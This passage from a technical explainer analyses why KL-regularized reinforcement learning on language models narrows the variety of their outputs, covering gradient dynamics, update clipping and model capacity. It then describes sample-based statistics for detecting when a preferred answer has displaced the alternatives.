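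For any β above zero, the usual KL divergence from the optimal policy to the filtered reference is infinite, because the policy gives invalid outputs a little probability and the filtered reference gives them none. A developer therefore can't train towards the filtered reference by minimising that divergence directly. Removing the penalty doesn't work either, because at β = 0 every fully valid policy has the same expected reward, so one that always answers "1" scores as well as one that alternates.

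The filtered reference can itself look collapsed. Suppose a reference model refuses to name the cat 90% of the time, suggests "Smoky" 9.9% of the time and "Ash" 0.1% of the time. Removing the refusals makes both names ten times as likely, so "Smoky" rises to 99% and "Ash" to 1%. To a user, training seems to have replaced the refusals with a single stock answer. The policy is concentrated on one output, but "Smoky" has not displaced "Ash". It was already 99 times as likely as "Ash" in the reference model, where the refusals hid the difference.

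An entropy bonus does change the odds between tied answers. If the bonus has coefficient η and the KL penalty has coefficient β, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimal policy is proportional to

π₀(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(r(y)/(β+η)).

The odds between tied answers are then the reference odds raised to the power β/(β+η). With η = β, odds of 99 to 1 become about 10 to 1.

The reference odds don't fully explain the 1-or-2 experiment. When rewards are tied, an optimal policy keeps the base model's preference, but some runs ended on "2", against that preference. The runs that ended on "1" fit the explanation only if the base model almost never gave "2" in the correct format. Otherwise, training must have widened the gap between the probabilities of the two answers.

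### How training widens a lead between tied answers

Two completions with the same reward have the same advantage, but the gradient multiplies each advantage by the completion's probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* points out that the more likely completion therefore gets the larger update.

Consider three completions with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and starting probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, trained without a KL penalty. The expected reward is 1 − p₃, so both valid completions have an advantage of p₃. Under exact gradient flow, the logits change at the rates

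dz₁/dt = p₁p₃, dz₂/dt = p₂p₃, dz₃/dt = −p₃(1 − p₃),

and the lead of the first completion over the second changes according to

d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = p₃(p₁ − p₂).

The right-hand side is positive as long as the first completion is ahead and the policy still makes mistakes, so the lead keeps growing even though both completions receive the same reward.

Two quantities stay constant during training, so we can calculate the whole path. One is the sum of the logits, since the three rates above add up to zero. The other is e^(−z₁) − e^(−z₂). Since p₁ is e^(z₁) divided by the sum e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃), e^(−z₁) falls at a rate of p₃ divided by that sum, and e^(−z₂) falls at the same rate.

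If each logit starts as the logarithm of its completion's probability, e^(−z₁) starts at 3.33 and e^(−z₂) at 5. Their difference stays at 1.67, so the lead is

p₁/p₂ = e^(−z₂)/e^(−z₁) = 1 + 1.67/e^(−z₁).

As z₁ rises, e^(−z₁) falls towards zero and the lead grows without limit.

| Time | Valid outputs | First completion | Second completion | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
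| 5.6 | 84.4% | 56.3% | 28.1% | 2 |
| 20 | 96.2% | 72.2% | 24.1% | 3 |
| 51 | 98.7% | 80.1% | 18.6% | 4.3 |
| 335 | 99.8% | 90.8% | 9.1% | 10 |
| 36,000 | 99.999% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 100 |

The filtered reference would give the two valid completions 60% and 40%. The second completion gains probability at first, as the policy produces fewer invalid outputs. Displacement begins once about 98.3% of outputs are valid, when the second completion drops below its starting probability of 20%.

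The lead then grows very slowly, because its growth depends on mistakes that are becoming rarer. In the long run it grows with the square root of time, so a lead ten times as large takes about a hundred times as long to reach. A tie therefore doesn't protect the less likely answer, but the model would still give both answers if training stopped soon after its accuracy levelled off.

How far the lead grows depends on the starting model. With the same starting odds of 3 to 2, but only 10% valid outputs, the lead reaches about 11 to 1 by the time 98.7% of outputs are valid. With 1% valid outputs at the start, it reaches about 33 to 1, and the second completion ends up with a probability below 3%. Weak starting models are more vulnerable because the leading answer's probability has further to rise, and its lead grows as it rises. A small initial lead matters much less if the model is already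 fairly good. Starting probabilities of 0.26 and 0.24 give a lead of only 1.4 to 1 at the same point.

Dividing advantages by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, leaves this path unchanged in the exact calculation but speeds up the later part. The standard deviation shrinks as mistakes become rare, so dividing by it keeps the updates larger. The lead then grows roughly in proportion to time and reaches 100 after about 270 units of time instead of 36,000.

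The natural gradient raises the logits of tied completions at the same rate, so their odds stay at 3 to 2 and the policy approaches the filtered reference. The ordinary gradient, not the reward, therefore causes the growing lead.

A KL penalty pulls the odds back towards 3 to 2, but a weak one does so slowly. At the point in the table where the lead is 4.3, the reward's gradient increases the logarithm of the lead by 0.0082 per unit of time, and an exact KL penalty would reduce that logarithm by about 0.35β per unit of time. At β = 0.001 the penalty's effect is about one twenty-third the size of the reward's, while at β = 0.04 it is already larger. The optimal policy has a lead of 1.5 in both cases, but with the weak penalty, training first passes through much more lopsided policies, and a run could easily end at one of them.

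### Sampling noise

Real training estimates the gradient from samples, so one of two equally likely answers with the same reward can become more likely than the other, and an answer that starts out less likely can overtake one with the same reward. Neither can happen under exact gradient flow.

Suppose "1" and "2" are equally likely, and a group of eight samples contains three replies of "1", one of "2" and four in the wrong format. The average reward is 0.5, so each valid reply has an advantage of 0.5. The update then pushes "1" up three times and "2" only once. This difference is due to chance, but it makes "1" slightly more likely in the next group, and from then on the average update also favours "1". Sinha and colleagues likewise call exact ties unstable.

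If the less common answer, "2", happens to do well in a few early groups, it can overtake "1", and training will then widen its lead instead. This could explain why some runs in the 1-or-2 experiment ended on "2".

In GRPO, this noise disappears once every sample in a group is valid, because all the advantages are then zero. A method that uses the raw reward, without subtracting an average, keeps changing the policy. With two valid answers and a step size of α, sampling the first answer raises the log-ratio by 2αp₂, and sampling the second lowers it by 2αp₁. These changes average to zero, so the policy drifts at random. But as one answer's probability approaches 1, the changes become very small or very rare, so the policy spends most of its time strongly favoring one answer or the other. Something similar may have happened in the path-finding experiment described earlier, where the transformer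 trained without a penalty kept losing valid paths after reaching 100% accuracy.

Sinha and colleagues tested GRPO in a small grid world where two end points had the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. The policy reached both early in training. Later, even with an entropy bonus, nearly all its samples ended at the point with 35 paths.

In the grid world, one outcome started with a lead because there were more ways to reach it. The same can happen in text. If a model has many ways of phrasing one correct answer and few ways of phrasing another, the first answer can start with a large lead even if no single phrasing of it is common. The grid world is only one small example, but it shows that collapse among tied outcomes can happen even when the policy has found the alternatives.

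### When the model can't represent the filtered reference

The calculations so far give every completion its own logit. A language model generates one token at a time and uses the same parameters for every completion, so it may not be able to represent the filtered reference.

To reproduce the filtered reference, a model would have to give each next token the probability

π₀(token | prefix) · V(prefix + token) / V(prefix),

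where V is the chance that the reference model would go on to produce a valid output from that point. In a mathematics problem, the model would need to know at every step how often each possible continuation leads to the right answer. Repeating one memorised solution is much easier, since it only requires one likely token at each position. Dymetman cites earlier proofs that for some simple validity checks, no standard language model can match the filtered reference.

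If the model cannot represent the filtered reference, training has to choose among the policies it can represent, and a small β makes validity count for much more than variety. In one of Dymetman's examples, the reference model gives five outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are valid. One candidate policy is 93% valid and keeps the three valid outputs in their original proportions. Another is 98% valid but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. Their KL divergences from the reference model are 0.44 and 1.22. The second policy's expected reward is 0.05 higher and its KL penalty is 0.78β larger, so the objective ranks it higher whenever β is below 0.064.

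Dymetman also trained a tiny language model that can't represent the filtered reference. It generates sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so 27 sequences are possible. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, which is true of nine. The base model produces valid sequences about 35% of the time.

The trained policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token using only the one before it. The last token has to match the first, but the model chooses it without access to the first. Dymetman calculated the expected reward, the KL penalty and their gradients exactly by enumerating all 27 sequences, so there was no sampling noise. The table shows the policies that gradient ascent reached.

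| 1/β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over many others |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered reference has an entropy of about 2.0 and gives nearly half its probability to the six valid sequences other than 000, 111 and 222. At 1/β = 10, the trained policy gave almost no probability to those six or to two of the other three. The pattern was similar for eight randomly generated base models. At 1/β = 50, an average of 99.6% of the trained policies' outputs were valid, and their average entropy was 0.23.

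A bigram model can stay much closer to the filtered reference, but only by producing more invalid outputs. Dymetman found the bigram policy that minimises the KL divergence from the filtered reference to the policy, a measure that heavily penalises missing valid outputs. Only 39% of that policy's outputs were valid.

The bigram model's limits explain only part of the collapse. They force the loss of six of the nine valid sequences, but the optimisation removes two more. In a fully valid bigram policy, each middle token can follow only one first token, because otherwise the model would sometimes end on the wrong token. At most three valid sequences can therefore survive. A bigram model can keep three by choosing the first token at random and copying it twice, which produces only 000, 111 and 222. If this policy keeps the three sequences in their original proportions, it is just as valid as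 a policy that always writes 000 and has a smaller KL divergence from the base model. It therefore scores higher on the penalised objective at every β.

Dymetman also tested a trigram model, which sees both earlier tokens and can represent the filtered reference exactly. Gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed when β was small. Dymetman explains that the large early gains in validity drive the policy towards a single output before it can get close to the filtered reference. Starting from a solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse. Lowering β in stages may therefore preserve more variety than starting with a very small value, though Dymetman didn't pursue this further.

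A transformer can use all the earlier tokens, so it doesn't have the bigram model's particular weakness. Its limits are more likely to matter for long outputs, where the chance of eventually reaching a valid answer is hard to predict. They can't explain the collapse in the 1-or-2 experiment, because the same model learned a nearly even split when trained with a modified reward.

### Update clipping

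Update clipping can reduce variety even when the reward has nothing to do with the output. PPO and GRPO usually generate a batch of samples and then make several updates from it. To keep these updates from going too far, they compare each token's current probability with its probability under the policy that generated the batch. If ρ is the ratio of the two and A is the advantage, a common setting maximises

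min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A),

where clip replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. When A is positive, the objective stops rewarding further increases once the ratio passes 1.2. When A is negative, it stops rewarding further decreases once the ratio falls below 0.8.

Both limits mainly affect rare tokens. A token that starts at 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%, while a token that starts at 90% would have to reach 108%, which is impossible. The upper limit therefore holds back rare tokens that are becoming more likely, which reduces entropy. The lower limit increases entropy by protecting rare tokens that are becoming less likely. It stops the token that starts at 1% from being pushed far below 0.8%.

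Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) prove in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that the two limits have these opposite effects in a simplified model of training. The proof assumes that one token has nearly all the probability at each position, which is often close to the truth. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions before training on grade-school maths problems, and at 92% of positions after 360 training steps. When they instead started from a model with random weights, whose token probabilities are nearly uniform, clipping had no consistent effect and entropy stayed roughly constant.

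Park and colleagues trained models on random rewards to separate the effect of clipping from that of the reward. Such rewards favour no output on average, so without clipping they should have no systematic effect on entropy. With the usual clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the upper limit had the stronger effect, and entropy fell. This happened with Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, and adding a KL penalty to the loss didn't change the direction of the effects. Relaxing the upper limit raised entropy, and relaxing the lower limit reduced it.

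They also measured the effect of each limit on a single update, this time with real rewards. They made identical copies of a partly trained 3-billion-parameter model and its optimiser state, then gave each copy the same next update with different limits switched on. The upper limit reduced the average entropy per token by about 0.0015, and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. These changes are small, but they could add up over the many updates in a training run.

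A model can still produce many different completions after its entropy per token falls, because the entropy of a whole completion is the expected sum of the entropies at its positions. If a model writes 500 tokens with an average entropy of 0.01 nats, the total is 5 nats, the same as for about 150 equally likely completions. The random-reward experiments therefore show that clipping pushes a model towards less variety, but they don't show that clipping alone can cause a complete collapse.

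Clipping causes only part of the fall in entropy under real rewards. When Park and colleagues removed the upper limit and kept the lower one, entropy rose under random rewards but still fell under real ones, although less than with both limits. In a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the upper limit also raised the average share of maths problems solved at least once in 32 attempts from 53.5% to 58.5%, with almost no change in average accuracy.

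Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, compared two versions of GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model. The ordinary version made eight updates per batch, and the other made only one. With a single update, the policy being trained is still the one that generated the samples, so every probability ratio is 1 and clipping never takes effect. In both versions, entropy per token started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon came close to zero.

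So the loss of entropy in those runs didn't depend on clipping. Xu and colleagues agree with Park and colleagues about the direction of clipping's effect, because the tokens that hit the upper limit in their experiments were mostly ones whose updates would have increased entropy. Raising that limit can therefore slow the loss of entropy, but switching clipping off by making one update per batch doesn't prevent it.

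## How can samples show whether the preferred output has displaced the alternatives?

Displacement is a change in probabilities, so detecting it takes samples from both the tuned model and the reference model. A developer who samples only the tuned model may find that 92% of its answers are "Smoky", but can't tell whether the reference model already favoured that name as strongly. To find out, the developer can draw many completions from both models for the same prompts, group equivalent outputs, and compare the counts.

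### Prompts and samples

Each prompt should have several acceptable outputs, and the tester should choose all the prompts before seeing any results. Both models need the same wording, because small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 language models for one-word answers in 96 categories. When the prompt asked for a gemstone, 30% of the answers were "diamond". In a rerun with 44 models, the prompt asked for "a precious stone" instead, and the share rose to 88%. Trying two or three wordings of each prompt shows whether a result depends on the phrasing.

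The tuned model's samples are best compared with samples from the frozen model that reinforcement learning started from. An earlier pretrained model is a poor substitute because it may not have learned to answer questions. Parikh had to sample such models by letting them continue a text, and warns that this makes their answers look more unusual than they are.

Every sample should start a new conversation, with the same system prompt and length limit for both models. The temperature should be 1 so that the samples follow the model's own probabilities. Temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. The tester should also turn off top-k, top-p and min-p sampling, which discard unlikely tokens before each draw. If they discard the first token of an alternative, that alternative will never appear, however many samples the tester draws. *Sampling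 More, Getting Less* (2026) describes these rules as changing the "support or sharpness" of the distribution.

Hosted models don't always apply these settings. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, which should nearly eliminate variation, 47 of the 105 models gave answers as varied as before. A tester without access to the model's weights can run the same check on a few prompts. If the variety doesn't change with the requested temperature, the service probably isn't applying it.

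### Which outputs count as the same?

Comparing exact text works for one-word answers after some cleaning. Parikh converts replies to lower case, strips punctuation, keeps the last word, and merges plurals and spelling variants. For arithmetic problems, comparing the final answers is usually enough. Longer replies need to be grouped by meaning.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to group texts by meaning automatically. A second model judges whether each text in a pair implies the other, and the two share a group only if both implications hold. The second model can make mistakes, so a person should check a sample of the pairs it grouped together and a sample of the pairs it kept apart.

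d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoid the judge by using tasks in which a program both checks an answer and labels its group. In their meal-planning task, two valid plans count as the same if they use the same set of ingredients, whatever the quantities. In an arithmetic puzzle, 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 count as the same step. They repeated their analysis with broader groups, and most of the results held, although those for short Python programs depended more on the definition.

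How to group the outputs depends on which kind of variety the tester wants. Grouping by name suits a test for different cat names but not one for different styles of reply. The tester should choose the grouping rule before counting and apply it to both models. Whoever groups the outputs should preferably not know which model wrote each one, and can mark each as acceptable or not at the same time.

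It helps to read a list of the groups and their counts before calculating anything. *Beyond One Output* (2026) points out that a single diversity score does not show how the outputs repeat. Two models can have the same score even though one repeats a good name and the other repeats a refusal.

### All samples and acceptable samples

"Smoky" has displaced "Ash" if its share of all samples rose after tuning and the share of "Ash" fell. A fall in "Ash" alone doesn't show displacement, because "Ash" would also become rarer if the tuned model refused more often.

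Comparing only the acceptable samples from the reference and tuned models shows whether training kept the odds between the names. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that if the names earn equal rewards, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps the reference model's odds. The reference model's acceptable samples therefore estimate how often the tuned model should produce each name if it has learned only to avoid unacceptable answers.

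Comparing the tuned model with the reference model and with the filtered reference, which keeps only the reference model's acceptable outputs, can give different results. Suppose the reference model refuses 90% of the time and suggests "Smoky" and "Ash" 5% of the time each, while the tuned model never refuses and suggests "Smoky" 92% of the time and "Ash" 8%. "Ash" has risen from 5% to 8% of all samples, so training has not displaced it. But it has fallen from 50% to 8% of acceptable samples, so the tuned model is far from the filtered reference.

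Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, separate these effects with an exact formula. If p is the probability of an acceptable output, then

total entropy = h(p) + p × (entropy among acceptable outputs) + (1 − p) × (entropy among the rest),

where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether the output will be acceptable.

In the first cat-name example, total entropy fell partly because the model stopped refusing, as intended, and partly because it lost variety among acceptable names, which was not wanted. Of the reference model's entropy of 1.03, 0.50 came from uncertainty about whether it would refuse and 0.53 from the choice between names. The entropy among acceptable names was 0.66 both before and after removing the refusals, but only 0.10 in the collapsed policy.

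### The measures and their estimators

Suppose 100 samples for one prompt fall into three groups of 90, 6 and 4. In the table, nᵢ is the number of samples in group i and n is the total.

| Measure | Estimate | Value for 90, 6 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-output share | largest nᵢ / n | 90% |
| Probability that two samples match | Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / [n(n − 1)] | 0.813 |
| Effective number of outputs | 1 / match probability | 1.23 |
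| Distinct outputs | number of groups observed | 3 |
| Unseen probability (Good–Turing) | number of groups with nᵢ = 1, divided by n | 0% |
| Plug-in entropy | −Σ (nᵢ/n) log(nᵢ/n) | 0.39 |

The top-output share is the easiest to interpret, and it has an exact 95% interval, here from 82% to 95%. For x matching samples out of n, the lower end is the 2.5% quantile of a Beta(x, n − x + 1) distribution and the upper end is the 97.5% quantile of a Beta(x + 1, n − x) distribution. *Metaprop*, an article on statistical software for combining proportions, explains that because counts are whole numbers, this interval is conservative, meaning that it covers the true share at least 95% of the time.

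That guarantee holds only if the tester names the output in advance. If the tester instead picks the most frequent output in the sample, its share of the sample tends to be higher than its true share. With two equally likely outputs and ten samples, the more frequent one has an average share of 62%, though its true share is 50%. The tester can avoid this bias by using one batch to find the top output and a second batch to measure its share.

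The match probability uses every group. It is the fraction of pairs of samples that fall in the same group, and it is unbiased for independent samples. Summing the squared shares is not equivalent, because it also counts each sample as matching itself. With eight samples from ten equally likely outputs, this sum averages 0.21 instead of the correct 0.10.

The inverse of the match probability is an effective number of outputs. A value of 3 means two samples match as often as they would if there were three equally likely outputs. In the table, the value of 1.23 is close to 1 because the two smaller groups hardly affect how often samples match. Yu and colleagues use a different effective number, the exponential of the entropy, which gives rare outputs more weight. This measure is 1.48 for the same counts, so a report should state which effective number it uses.

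Distinct outputs are easy to count but hard to compare. The number grows with the number of samples, and among acceptable outputs it also grows with accuracy. d'Aliberti and colleagues give the expected number of distinct correct outputs in K samples as

Σ [1 − (1 − Pq)ᴷ],

where P is the probability of a correct answer, q is one output's share of the correct answers, and the sum runs over the correct outputs.

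Suppose the reference model is right 20% of the time and divides its correct answers equally among three outputs. Eight samples from it contain 1.27 distinct correct outputs on average. If the tuned model is always right but divides its answers 80%, 10% and 10% among the same outputs, that average rises to 2.14, while the effective number of correct outputs falls from 3 to 1.5. Samples from the tuned model include more of the correct outputs because fewer of them are wrong, even though its correct answers are more repetitive.

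The Good–Turing estimate is an estimate of the chance that the next sample will be an output that hasn't appeared yet. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines it as the fraction of the sample consisting of items that appear exactly once. If the group of six had been six different names, the estimate would be 6%. McCabe and Huang state in *SENECA* (2026) that its bias is at most 1/n, where n is the number of samples. Some outputs may still be missing when the estimate is zero. If every sample is different, the estimate is 100%, which gives little information about how many outputs there are.

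Plug-in entropy is calculated by using the observed shares as the true probabilities. The estimate is too low on average because outputs missing from the sample are given zero probability. Ten equally likely outputs have an entropy of 2.30 nats, but the plug-in estimate from ten samples averages only 1.77. The estimate has no such error for a policy that always gives the same output. Small samples can therefore make the reference model look less varied than it is and hide part of the drop in entropy after training.

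The Chao–Shen estimator partly corrects for outputs missing from the sample. It multiplies each observed share by one minus the Good–Turing estimate, then divides each output's contribution to the entropy by the chance that the output would appear in the sample. McCabe and colleagues tested it on ten answers per question from five models. On biomedical questions, it reduced the mean squared error from 1.6–2.0 to 1.0–1.3, measured against the entropy from 100 samples.

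The correction fails when every output appears exactly once, because the adjusted shares are then all zero. It also has little effect when no output appears exactly once. McCabe and Huang add that no entropy estimator is unbiased in general, and that low-bias estimators can vary a lot from sample to sample. The match probability is safer for comparisons based on few samples.

### When an alternative never appears

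Even if all 100 samples are "Smoky", the model may still be able to produce other outputs. If their combined probability is q, the chance of missing them in all 100 samples is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once q exceeds 2.95%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that q is below about 3%. The exact two-sided interval has a slightly higher upper limit of 3.6%, because half of the 5% error allowance is for errors in the other direction.

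An output that never appears in a model's samples may still have some probability, just as a trial with no cases of a side effect hasn't shown that the drug never causes it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives 3/n as a shortcut for the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate when there are no cases in n observations and n is more than 30.

How strongly samples count for or against displacement depends on how common the alternative was before training. The table's middle column assumes that the alternative's probability hasn't changed. The last column gives the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing the alternative at least once, which is log(0.05)/log(1 − q), rounded up, where q is its probability per sample.

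| Probability before training | Chance of missing it in 100 samples | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 2% | 13% | 149 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

If an alternative had a 10% probability before training and training didn't change it, 100 samples would miss it only about 3 times in 100,000, so its absence is strong evidence that it has become rarer. If the alternative started at 1%, its absence from 100 samples means very little. The tester would need 299 samples without it to conclude with 95% confidence that its probability is now below 1%.

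Many rare alternatives will often be missing from samples by chance, too. If 20 alternatives each have a 1% probability under the reference model, 100 samples from that model will miss about seven of them on average. A list of alternatives that disappeared after training will therefore include some that are still as likely as before.

The tester also has to estimate the earlier probability from samples. Suppose "Pewter" appears three times in 100 reference samples and never in 100 tuned ones. If both models were equally likely to produce it, all three appearances would come from the reference model 12% of the time. With five appearances, the chance is 3%. At this sample size, an alternative seen only once or twice in the reference samples can't provide convincing evidence of displacement.

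Small samples from each prompt can still give useful averages over many prompts. Parikh drew eight answers per category from each model, which is reasonable for comparing models across 96 categories. But eight identical answers to one prompt show only that the alternatives have a combined probability below 31%.

### Scoring known alternatives directly

A tester with access to token probabilities can measure the probability of an alternative that is too rare to appear in samples. Adding the log-probabilities of its tokens gives the log-probability of the whole completion. The sum has to include the token that ends the text, because otherwise the score for "Ash" also covers longer replies that start with "Ash".

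Scoring the same completion under both models gives its change in probability with no sampling error. The scores clearly show a fall from one in a thousand to one in a million, but most batches of 100 samples would miss the completion under either model. Scoring two completions shows how the log-odds between them changed. The best policy under a KL penalty leaves these log-odds unchanged if the completions earn the same reward, so any change measures how far training has departed from that policy.

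However, the score applies to one exact wording. "Ash" could become rarer as a bare answer because the model now more often writes "How about Ash?" The probability of the name is the sum over all wordings that suggest it, and the tester can list only some of them. A high total for the listed wordings proves that the alternative has survived, but if the total is low, the alternative may survive in wordings the tester missed. Sampling both models first helps to find the common wordings.

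Parikh scored about six leading answers per category in open models at different stages of training, then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. The rescaled probabilities show how the answers compare with each other but not how likely the model is to give any of them, so a test for displacement also needs the original probabilities.

For a model that reasons before it answers, the probability of an answer is a sum over every possible line of reasoning. There are too many to list, but the tester can sample 100 of them, compute each candidate answer's probability after each one, and average the results. This average can show that an answer still has some probability even if it never appeared in the samples, although it can miss an answer that depends on a rare line of reasoning.

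### Common errors

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, makes any model look collapsed. Low temperatures have a similar but weaker effect. If a model chooses between two one-token names with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the more likely name appears in 69% of samples at a temperature of 0.5, 88% at 0.2, and all of them under greedy decoding. Comparing two models at the same low temperature doesn't fix this, because it hides variety in both.

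Counting paraphrases as different can make a collapsed model look diverse. If a model suggests "Smoky" in 100 differently worded sentences, comparing the exact text gives 100 distinct outputs and a match probability of zero. Scores based on text similarity can have the same problem. In Parikh's pilot test of one such score, ernie-4.5 came out as the most unusual model, but mainly because of its long replies and formatting. When limited to one word, it gave fairly conventional answers.

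Samples from a single prompt show only what happened on that prompt. The uncertainty in an average over prompts depends partly on how much results vary between prompts, so drawing thousands of samples for each of three prompts won't make the average precise. Repeatedly resampling the prompts with replacement and recalculating the average gives an interval that accounts for this variation.

Pooling outputs from different prompts can completely hide collapse. If a model has one fixed answer to each of 50 prompts and the answers all differ, the effective number of outputs in the pooled samples is about 50, even though it is 1 for each prompt. Pooling separate training runs can also hide collapse, because one run may settle on "1" and another on "2", as happened in the 1-or-2 experiment.

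Even when the tester compares samples only within prompts, adding up the matching pairs across prompts gives too much weight to prompts with many acceptable samples. A prompt with 100 acceptable samples has 4,950 pairs, while one with 10 has 45. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore calculate a match rate for each prompt and weight all prompts equally. The tester should average the match probabilities before converting them to an effective number. Otherwise, a few prompts with very low match probabilities could dominate the result.

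The probability that two acceptable outputs match can be estimated only for prompts with at least two acceptable samples. If the reference model rarely succeeds on hard prompts, only the tuned model may have enough acceptable samples on them, and the two models' averages will then cover different prompts. d'Aliberti and colleagues acknowledge this effect in their own averages. They require each model to have at least 20 prompts with enough acceptable samples, but comparing the models only on prompts where both have enough removes the problem more directly.

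Mean reward and accuracy can both look normal throughout a collapse. *Evaluation Blindness* cites a deployed system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

The KL divergence is no better at detecting collapse. Complete collapse onto an output that had a probability of 50% in the reference model produces a divergence of only 0.69. Removing refusals from a model that refused 90% of the time, without changing the odds between the acceptable answers, is harmless but produces a divergence of 2.30, more than three times as large.

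Training logs often report entropy too, but Yu and colleagues point out that this is usually an average over tokens. It doesn't separate successful outputs from failed ones, or differences in wording from differences in substance. A model's entropy could fall because it settled on one way to phrase each name, even if it still suggested all of them.

### A worked comparison

The counts in this example are invented. A developer asks both models to suggest a name for a grey cat and draws 300 samples from each at a temperature of 1, with no truncation. The developer has identified "Smoky" as the tuned model's preferred output from an earlier batch. The developer groups the replies by name, with all refusals in one group.

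| Output | Reference model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Smoky" | 108 | 276 |
| "Ash" | 66 | 14 |
| "Misty" | 36 | 3 |
| "Pewter" | 18 | 0 |
| "Slate" | 5 | 0 |
| Names that appeared once | 7 | 1 |
| Refusals | 60 | 6 |

The measures below use these counts, first for all 300 samples from each model and then for only the acceptable ones (240 from the reference model and 294 from the tuned model).

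| Measure | Reference, all | Tuned, all | Reference, acceptable | Tuned, acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "Smoky" | 36% | 92% | 45% | 94% |
| Share of "Ash" | 22% | 4.7% | 27.5% | 4.8% |
| Match probability | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Effective number of outputs | 4.3 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Distinct outputs | 13 | 5 | 12 | 4 |
| Good–Turing unseen probability | 2.3% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
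| Plug-in entropy | 1.65 | 0.36 | 1.43 | 0.27 |

The exact intervals for the share of "Smoky" among all samples are 31% to 42% before training and 88% to 95% after, so chance can't plausibly explain the rise. The tuned model produced "Smoky" 168 more times than the reference model did. Most of this gain was displacement, since 114 of the additional samples came at the expense of other names and 54 came from fewer refusals.

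If training had reduced refusals to 2% and kept the odds between names, "Smoky" would have made up about 44% of all samples and "Ash" about 27%. Instead, "Ash" fell to 4.7%. "Pewter" had an estimated probability of 6% in the reference model and never appeared in 300 samples from the tuned model, so its probability there is below 1% with 95% confidence. The evidence for "Slate" is weaker. If its probability hadn't changed, all five of its appearances would still have come from the reference model about 3% of the time, and the developer checked several names, which makes a chance result like this more likely. Names that appeared only once provide almost no evidence of a change, so the next step would be to score them directly.

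To find the cause of the displacement, the developer needs to know the rewards and β as well as the samples. The odds of "Smoky" over "Ash" grew by a factor of 12. If the two names had equal rewards, the training process would have caused that growth. But if the reward for "Smoky" was 0.01 higher and β was 0.004, the tilted distribution would predict the same growth.

Suppose "Smoky" earns 1.00, every other name earns 0.99 and a refusal earns 0, and training raises the average reward from 0.80 to 0.98. Reducing refusals to 2% without changing the relative odds of the names would have raised it to 0.975, so the loss of variety added less than 0.005.

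The developer then repeats the test on four more prompts. The table gives the match probability among acceptable samples for all five.

| Prompt | Reference model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Name for a grey cat | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Title for a ghost story | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Idea for a quick dinner | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Topic for a school speech | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Name for a sailing boat | 0.22 | 0.24 |

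After tuning, the average rises from 0.26 to 0.62, which corresponds to a fall in the effective number of outputs from 3.8 to 1.6. But no single prompt is close to the new average. Three prompts now almost always produce the same output, while the ghost-story titles and boat names are almost as varied as before.

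## What have sample-based checks shown about trained models?

Most recent measurements come from reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because a program can easily check thousands of their answers. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model's benchmark score is its average pass@k over all the problems.

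A tester who draws n samples and finds c correct ones could use c/n in place of p, but the result would be too low on average. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, gives the standard unbiased estimator:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain at least one correct answer. With one correct answer in 256 samples, it puts pass@64 at 25%, while the c/n shortcut gives 22%.

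When k equals n, the estimate for a single problem can only be 0 or 1, which makes it noisy. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, and is tested twice with 256 samples each time, there is a 46% chance that it will solve the problem in only one of the two tests.

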